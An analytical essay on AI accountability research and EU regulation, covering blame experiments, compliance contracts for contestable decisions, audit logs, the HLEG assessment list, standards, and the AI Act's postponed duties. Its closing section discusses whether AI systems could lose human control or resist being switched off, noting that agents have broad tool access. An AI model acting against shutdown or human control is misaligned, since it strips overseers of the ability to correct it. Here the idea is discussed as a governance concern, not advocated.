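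The figures for moral culpability are unusable. The slides list two means for the human driver, 3.37 in the comparison with the silent car and 2.07 in the comparison with the explaining car. The explaining car scored 3.05, so the human would be more culpable than that car by the first figure and less culpable by the second. Recalculating the tests from the means and standard deviations reproduces the result for blame but neither result for culpability.

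If the blame result is real, it has at least two possible explanations. People may judge a car more harshly when they notice that it is a machine, and Theodorou concludes in his thesis that we find machine-like systems harder to forgive. Participants may also have objected to what the car told them. They were distressed that it chose victims by social value, and most would have preferred a random choice. Theodorou also suggests in his slides that learning this drove their judgements. A fourth group, whose car gave an innocuous reason such as having more room to brake on one side, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

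On the second explanation, the extra blame is a success for transparency, because transparency exposed a rule that people had good reason to reject. But the participants blamed the car, which in Theodorou's account cannot be responsible, rather than whoever wrote the rule. Wortham and colleagues cite research that found the reverse, with more transparency shifting credit and blame from robots to people. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports a much larger set of experiments, with 2,668 participants, in which people also misplaced responsibility. They held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for an accident than the passengers of an ordinary taxi, although neither had any control over the vehicle. Public intuition is evidently an unreliable way to identify who should be held accountable, so organisations need a procedure for doing so.

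### Why an explanation does not show that rules were followed

*Contestable Black Boxes*, a 2020 paper by Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues in the Umeå group, examines such a procedure. It starts from Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which provides a right to contest decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The paper argues that researchers had focused far more on explaining decisions than on contesting them, and that an explanation does not settle the main question.

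Under the mortgage norm, the bank should lend if payments stay below 30% of expected income. Suppose the bank tells a rejected couple that their income was too low. That may accurately describe what the software did, but the couple still cannot tell whether the bank broke its norm. They would need to know which income figure the system used, which version of the norm applied that day and whether the bank had any exceptions. Someone could try to work this out from a fuller explanation, but the answer would depend on how accurate and detailed the explanation was, and on how the reader interpreted the law.

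People need an explanation to judge whether a decision is worth contesting. They also need to know that a machine made the decision and that they may challenge it. Checking whether the decision followed the rules is a separate task.

### The compliance contract and the Lufthansa case

Aler Tubella and colleagues propose that every contestable system come with a "compliance contract", a formal specification of the constraints that each part of the system must meet. Contesting a decision then means asking for a check on whether the system kept to the contract in that instance.

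Theodorou and Dignum give the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Customers complained, and the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, investigated. Lufthansa first replied that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The authority eventually cleared the airline, but applied the principle that machines are never accountable, making clear that automation had no bearing on the matter.

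The first step in building the contract is elicitation, in which developers and lawyers list the laws and standards that apply, here the rules on monopolies, consumer protection and discrimination. The list would include the two points that cleared Lufthansa: the cheaper booking tiers had sold out, leaving only more expensive ones, and prices within each tier were comparable to those of previous years.

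Next comes interpretation, because nobody can test "comparable" as it stands. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest two norms:

1. Cheaper tiers must be fully booked before more expensive tiers go on sale.
2. Prices in a tier must stay within 30% of that tier's five-year average for the same route and day.

The developers then write the norms in a rule-based language that a program can check. Finally, managers, engineers and lawyers discuss the contract, along with users and regulators "where possible". If the regulator accepts the contract, the company can dismiss a complaint by showing that it met the norms.

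The two norms are much easier to check than the law behind them, but they still allow large price increases. Suppose a flight has tiers at €100, €150 and €200, and the bankruptcy sends so many passengers to Lufthansa that the first two sell out in an hour. Everyone who books later pays €200, and the airline has followed both norms. That may be acceptable, since airline pricing normally works this way. The second norm has a less obvious gap. If a tier has averaged €100 for five years, the airline may charge €130 this year, which raises the five-year average to €106 and next year's limit to about €138. The limit the year after that is almost €148, so a fare that rises to the limit each year could climb by nearly half in three years without a violation.

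Once a regulator approves a contract, it has agreed that the norms represent the law, and a passenger who finds a gap between the two may have nobody to complain to. Passengers have the most reason to look for such gaps, yet consulting them is optional under the method.

### Re-examining a past decision

To check the contract after a complaint, an auditor needs the inputs the system received and the relevant state of the world at the time. For Lufthansa, the auditor needs to know when each tier sold out, when the next went on sale and what each cost throughout. If the system learns from new data, the auditor must also test the version that made the decision. Aler Tubella and colleagues recommend version control, the ordinary software practice of saving every change so that developers can restore an earlier version.

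An organisation could check every decision this way, or even force the system to obey the norms. Theodorou and Dignum think this could be slow and expensive, and that it may be cheaper to check only contested decisions and pay the penalties for violations. The cost argument is weaker now that Gupta and colleagues have run monitors over millions of decisions. Checking only contested decisions also depends on people complaining, and many will not know that they should. For example, a traveller cannot see that an airline is holding back cheaper seats. Even when someone does complain about a job rejection, that single case cannot reveal unequal offer rates.

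Aler Tubella and colleagues also acknowledge that legal rules can be hard to express in a formal language, especially when they depend on causes and consequences or on extensive knowledge of the world. They expect the method to work best where regulation is clear and concerns the system's own behaviour. Lufthansa is a favourable example because its booking tiers fit that description well. They also recognise that the method needs real-world implementations, since they had only begun to consider how to do the monitoring.

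Exhaustive records may also conflict with privacy and data protection. Theodorou and Dignum suggest that an auditor without a log could run the decision again under monitoring and still catch some violations. This might work for the mortgage, if the couple can supply their figures again and the bank has kept the old version of its software. It would not work for the first Lufthansa norm, because running the algorithm again would not show the order in which seats sold last year.

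### Transparency for the authorities

The passengers' complaints mattered in the Lufthansa case, but a public authority had to carry out the investigation. Söderlund's (2025) doctoral thesis, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, reaches a similar view of EU law in general. It compares what individuals and oversight bodies can find out under the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms) and the AI Act. Individuals' limited rights to information remain relevant but cannot secure lawful, ethical and robust AI on their own. National and EU authorities can find out much more, so Söderlund considers transparency towards them the crucial kind for enforcement.

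Inspection by an authority also solves much of the overload problem, since an authority can employ people who understand the technical records. But accountability then depends on the authority and, as Söderlund notes, on its resources, its commitment to enforcement and its independence from political and industry pressure. The legal power to inspect a system achieves little if the authority has no staff available to use it. Individual complaints therefore remain useful, both as a source of cases and as a check on an authority that has stopped investigating.

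### Software that gives an account

Cranefield and Oren ask what software agents would need to take part in accountability, by giving accounts of their actions and demanding them from others. Following earlier research on public bodies, they divide accountability into three phases: one party gives information, the other asks questions, and a judgement follows, possibly with a remedy.

In Theodorou and Dignum's invented example, robots are helping after an earthquake and a delivery of supplies arrives hours late. The human operator questions the delivery robot, which reports that it made way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle missing from its map. It had not requested a new map because its rules allowed this only when the current map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator reduces the limit to one hour and orders more frequent mapping, postponing the drones'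 maintenance to make time for it. A few days later, several drones break down. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator had not consulted a maintenance technician.

The robots supply most of the information, but the inquiry ends by identifying a human mistake. This is compatible with Theodorou's position. On one of his slides, he includes AI systems' ability to answer for a decision and identify errors as part of responsibility, which makes sense if the system provides the answer and people bear the consequences.

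Cranefield and Oren go further on sanctions. They expect a rational software agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid penalties. Bryson and Theodorou's argument about suffering does not rule this out, because a program can lower a score for missed deliveries without feeling anything. Such a penalty may well improve the robot's planning, but someone still has to hold the robot's owner to account, because the penalty does not compensate the people who waited for supplies or give the owner a reason to be careful.

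An agent must decide what to record before anyone knows what will go wrong, and whoever later demands an account may consider different information relevant. If the agent works for several clients at once, a full account to one could expose the affairs of another. Cranefield and Oren doubt that there is a provably correct choice of what to record, and suggest that organisations may have to set norms for their agents.

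## Making the requirements binding through standards and law

Companies can ignore these methods unless they are required to use them, and in 2019 the main European guidelines were not binding. The HLEG had at least tried to make the guidelines usable by turning its seven requirements into an assessment list of 131 questions that an organisation could ask about its own systems. Dignum and the roboticist Raja Chatila coordinated interviews to find out whether organisations could act on the list.

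### What organisations made of the assessment list

Thirteen interviewers, including Theodorou, spoke to organisations between late September and early November 2019. The organisers drew mainly on volunteers from the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum, and aimed for a spread of sectors and countries. Theodorou's lecture gives only a maximum of 50 organisations. *Progressing Towards Responsible AI* (2020), by three of the other interviewers, Scantamburlo, Cortés and Schacht, puts the number at 50 companies. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, adds that each interview took a day. An average of 3.6 people attended each interview, from chief executives to data protection officers, so the team heard from about 180 people.

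The interviewees generally approved of the guidelines, and found that answering the questions made them think about responsible AI. But they found the list too long, repetitive and abstract, and most could not use all of it. It mixed questions about a whole company with questions about a single project. Many questions applied to any software, and companies already dealt with some under the GDPR, ISO standards or the rules of their own sector. Small firms lacked tools and resources for the assessment, while large ones lacked trained people. Some interviewees worried that explaining a product would mean revealing what was new about it. Every organisation interpreted the principles differently, as the Umeå group's account of values would predict.

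The answers on regulation are harder to reconcile. The lecture reports a preference for soft regulation, because binding rules might harm competitiveness, and a wish for an EU agency if binding rules came anyway. Yet it also lists a means of enforcement and a clear statement of what organisations must do among the things that were missing, and it describes fines or certification as a good incentive. Perhaps different companies held these views, or perhaps the same companies wanted to know exactly what the rules were without facing penalties. The lecture gives no counts, so it is unclear how many preferred soft regulation or how strongly.

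The sample probably makes the list look better than it is. Companies that volunteer for a day-long interview about ethics are likely to care about it more than most, and Dignum belonged to the group that had written the questions, so the complaints are more credible than the praise.

The interviews were part of a pilot that involved more than 350 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The HLEG used the feedback to write *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), published in July 2020. ALTAI is shorter than the pilot version, separates legal obligations from recommendations and lets users skip questions that do not apply to them. The Umeå team then shortened it further. In *Assessment List for Responsible Development and Use of AI*, Dignum, Nieves and colleagues offer a "quick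 scan" of 15 questions about a system's effects on society, its technology and its governance.

Assessors still gave inconsistent answers after the wording was improved. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) compares how three researchers and a company each assessed the same system, a product recommender on a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods. For transparency, one researcher gave it zero and the other two gave moderate scores. The company gave the highest score, about 4, even though it had bought the recommender ready-made and its senior staff could not answer several questions about how it worked.

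Tokas and colleagues think ALTAI is useful for starting a discussion, although the company found it "very little useful" for evaluating the product. Four assessments of one system are not much evidence, and the researchers deliberately worked without the supplier's documents, as most buyers would have to. Even so, the score depends so much on who fills in the form that a regulator could hardly use it to justify a fine.

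### Policies, standards and "teeth"

As an alternative to high-level guidelines, Theodorou first proposes that an organisation write a concrete ethics policy that defines its terms and leaves "little to the imagination". The organisation should then check each project's requirements against that policy and the law. A bank that does this will at least interpret fairness the same way in its mortgage and credit-card departments, but another bank may still interpret it differently. Theodorou's lecture therefore moves on to standards, which set common requirements across organisations, and then to legislation, which would give the standards "teeth".

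Many of these standards were still drafts. The lecture lists thirteen IEEE projects, numbered P7000 to P7012, on subjects from data privacy to the fail-safe design of robots. It also lists work by an ISO and IEC committee on AI terminology. Theodorou stresses that older standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality management, still apply.

One of the drafts, P7001, dealt with the transparency of autonomous systems, and the IEEE has since published it as IEEE 7001-2021. It defines measurable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, so a buyer can ask for a level and an assessor can check that the system meets it. This is a clear improvement on a questionnaire on which four assessors give scores from 0 to 4. But the standard is voluntary, so manufacturers that find it inconvenient can ignore it.

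Bryson and Theodorou argue that, under ordinary liability, a company should be liable for what its AI system does if it cannot show that it took due care in building it. The company would not have to prove the system correct. Auditors and courts can already hold companies to account through financial records, access permissions and minutes of meetings, even though nobody can inspect employees' brains and some employees are careless or dishonest. Bryson and Theodorou argue that logs of an AI system's design and behaviour can be used in the same way.

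Theodorou and Dignum's best example is the car industry. They write that after every fatal driverless car crash up to that time, newspapers could report within a week what the car had perceived, how it had classified what it perceived, and what it was doing. To those who think checking every programmer's work is impossible, they reply that Apple already reviews the apps that individual programmers submit for the iPhone, and makes plenty of money.

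Bryson and Theodorou judge whether an organisation has taken enough care by the standard of good practice that the community has demonstrated, and they expect more of large organisations. For example, if most companies refuse on ethical grounds to sell their users' data, a company that does sell it has violated a known standard. Published standards therefore matter even where no statute mentions them, because a court can compare a company's conduct with them, and a company that has followed them has evidence of due care.

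They conclude that ordinary enforcement of liability should be enough to keep humans in control, though they also want international cooperation because technology companies operate across borders. They report little call for new legislation in their discussions in the United Kingdom. Theodorou's lecture cites their chapter for the claim that existing regulation needs "only some tuning".

This seems too optimistic. Bryson and Theodorou explain that car makers keep good logs because the industry is heavily regulated after a long history of deaths. They think other socially important systems should be required to keep such logs too, which means new regulation in sectors without such a rule. A fatal crash is also much harder to miss than an unfair rejection.

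Judging developers by good practice also has a weakness. Bryson and Theodorou complain of a "scandalous disregard" among developers for where their software and data come from. If that disregard is common, a careless company can argue that it was no worse than its competitors. Bryson and Theodorou would still hold the company accountable, since they call such conduct obviously poor and often illegal. But that requires a standard based on what developers ought to do rather than what they usually do, and someone has to write it down.

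European institutions also doubted that the existing law was enough. According to Larsson's *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*, the Commission found in its 2020 White Paper on AI that the law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission added that a lack of transparency makes it difficult to prove that anyone has broken the law, which is a serious problem for a system that relies on people to sue. The HLEG itself had called for a review of EU law and said that new legal measures might be necessary.

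### What the AI Act took from the guidelines

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, goes well beyond tuning by placing duties on the providers of high-risk systems before anyone has suffered harm. A provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must also give the organisations using the system enough information to use it properly, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

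Much of this resembles the HLEG's list. Stix reports that the Commission based the legal obligations in its first plans for high-risk systems on the group's seven requirements. Under Recital 7 of the final EU AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems should take the group's guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists all seven principles but describes them as non-binding.

The seven requirements did not all become equally strong duties. Those for which engineers can write a procedure carried over best. Oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency each have a clear counterpart among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Fairness comes in mostly through the data rules, which require providers to look for bias. Environmental well-being has no counterpart there, and the Act leaves it mainly to voluntary codes of conduct.

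Even these duties are fairly abstract. A provider of recruitment software knows that the software's accuracy must be "appropriate", but not what figure that means or how to measure it. EU product law usually solves this with harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the technical detail, then publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method satisfies the law.

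This is close to what Theodorou meant by "teeth". The standard remains voluntary, but the duty behind it is binding and carries penalties, so most companies will find it easier to follow the standard. However, the arrangement covers only standards from the European bodies, so a company that meets IEEE 7001 may have good evidence of its diligence but does not get the presumption of conformity.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

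The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and moved them to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, the affected uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Employers' recruitment systems and banks' credit scoring, which the Umeå group often uses as examples, therefore have sixteen more months without these duties.

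The main reason was that the standards were late. According to the law firm CMS, guidance was also late, and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Danish Standards explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that the EU wanted companies to have the standards before the duties applied, because the standards make it easier to translate legal requirements into everyday processes.

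The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the standards, but the legislators chose fixed dates. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by Paul, Weiss, points out that the deadlines apply whether or not the standards are ready. If they are not, companies will have to interpret the Act themselves, much as the interviewees had to interpret the guidelines in 2019. Still, fixed dates have an advantage, because a link could have rewarded anyone who slowed the standards down.

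The timetable supports one of Theodorou and Dignum's main concerns. Agreeing on what someone can check has taken much longer than agreeing on values. Theodorou's lecture described the work of making definitions concrete as "a long & hard process". The Commission published a White Paper proposing binding rules only ten months after the HLEG's guidelines. The Act took another four and a half years, and two years after that the standards were still not ready. The first high-risk duties will apply more than eight years after the guidelines.

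### Whether guidelines hold back the law

Hagendorff suspects that companies publish principles to ward off binding law, and some members of the HLEG had similar worries about their own work. Larsson recounts that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the process "ethics washing" and wrote that industry representatives and their allies had toned down draft prohibitions, including one on autonomous weapons. Another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, warned that ethics could serve as a "fig leaf" that makes a technology acceptable without changing it.

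Larsson accepts that many companies have an incentive to use guidelines to avoid regulation, but offers another explanation for why there are so many guidelines. AI developed faster than legislators could study it, so a softer approach made sense while research caught up. On this view, principles come first, followed by procedures, through legislation, standards and methods of assessment. Larsson adds that if guidelines were mainly a way to avoid regulation, the move from principles to procedures would meet considerable resistance, which might help tell the two explanations apart.

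Later events fit neither explanation perfectly. The guidelines did not stop the EU from passing a binding law, and they supplied part of its content, so the strong version of the objection fails in this case. The postponement could reflect resistance or slow technical work. The official reasons point to slow work, but officials would probably give them in either case.

Stix uses the HLEG as evidence that soft law can influence hard law, and asks what other groups could copy. Stix recommends a diverse membership, public feedback during and after drafting, and practical tools to accompany the principles. The HLEG had 52 members from several sectors, consulted the public on a draft, and then tested its list on companies. These practices all seem sensible, but a single success cannot show which of them mattered. A simpler explanation for the group's influence is that the Commission appointed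 it and then wrote the law. Most groups that write guidelines have no such sponsor, and Stix agrees that clear effects of ethics principles on government policy are "few and far between".

Another objection from the interviews was that certification could lead to lobbying. The lecture does not elaborate, but once a standard brings a legal advantage, whoever writes it decides much of what the law requires in practice. A large company can afford to send engineers to committee meetings for years, and it will prefer a standard that its products already meet. Larsson notes that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler thought industry already had too much control over the HLEG, whose members had far less legal power than the people who write a harmonised standard.

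Consumer groups can counter some of this. One of them, ANEC, represents consumers in standards work and had a seat on the HLEG. Some interviewees wanted external auditors approved by the EU, who would be harder to influence than a company's own staff. But auditors can only check a system against the standard they are given. If the standard is weak, a company could pass every audit and still do what the law was meant to prevent, as an airline could under the Umeå group's norm for ticket prices. Public authorities therefore need the expertise to reject weak standards before enforcing them.

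### Pace, direction and extinction

Theodorou and Dignum both continued to work on responsible AI. According to his *Short CV*, Theodorou became a research fellow at Umeå in April 2021 and co-founded a Swedish company, VeRAI, that June. Dignum has increasingly written for a general audience. In 2026 she took up the question of what to do about AI so powerful that some people fear it could end humanity, which the AI Act's high-risk list does not answer.

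Dignum's essay "Pacing is not direction", published in July on her site *Thinking in Public*, responds to a statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort on the pace of AI development. Dignum's title makes a fair point, since slowing AI down does not settle what AI should be for or who should control it.

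But pace affects whether a society can choose a direction for AI. Larsson thinks the speed of AI's development is probably a large part of why ethics guidelines came before law, and the EU has just postponed the main duties in its AI law because standards bodies could not keep up. Slower development would give them more time. Anyone who wants socio-legal governance therefore has good reason to care about pace, even if pace alone doesn't settle how AI should be governed.

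Dignum's September essay has a blunter title, "No, AI will not kill us all. But handing companies control without accountability might." She wrote it after journalists from at least five countries asked her about AI "taking control" and the probabilities of catastrophe circulating in the press. The second half of the title follows from her earlier work because it shifts attention from the machine to the people who own it.

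Someone who takes extinction risk seriously can agree with that half and still reject the first. The deterrence Bryson and Theodorou rely on may work for a mispriced ticket or a biased hiring system, but after an extinction there would be no court, no claimant and no company to pay. Even a smaller catastrophe could cost far more than any company is worth, so the threat of liability would deter too little. For such risks, the rules have to apply before anyone builds or releases the system.

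This objection applies to relying on liability, not to socio-legal governance as a whole. The AI Act already imposes duties before harm occurs, and a legislator could use the same means to require stricter tests or ban a system. The deeper disagreement is over whether a company could follow sensible rules and still lose control of a system it has built.

Bryson and Theodorou thought this very unlikely. They argue that engineers can easily limit which parts of a system can learn and what the system can access, and that these limits also make it more efficient. They write that no program for learning chess has any representation of its power switch or any access to guns, so none will ever shoot the person who comes to turn it off.

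That is true of chess programs, but it is a poor guide to the agents that developers now sell. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about computers, including how people switch them off, and customers give agents wide access to tools because a narrower system would be less useful. Engineers can still restrict that access, and probably should more often, but they can no longer assume that a system will know only what its task requires, as they can with a chess program.
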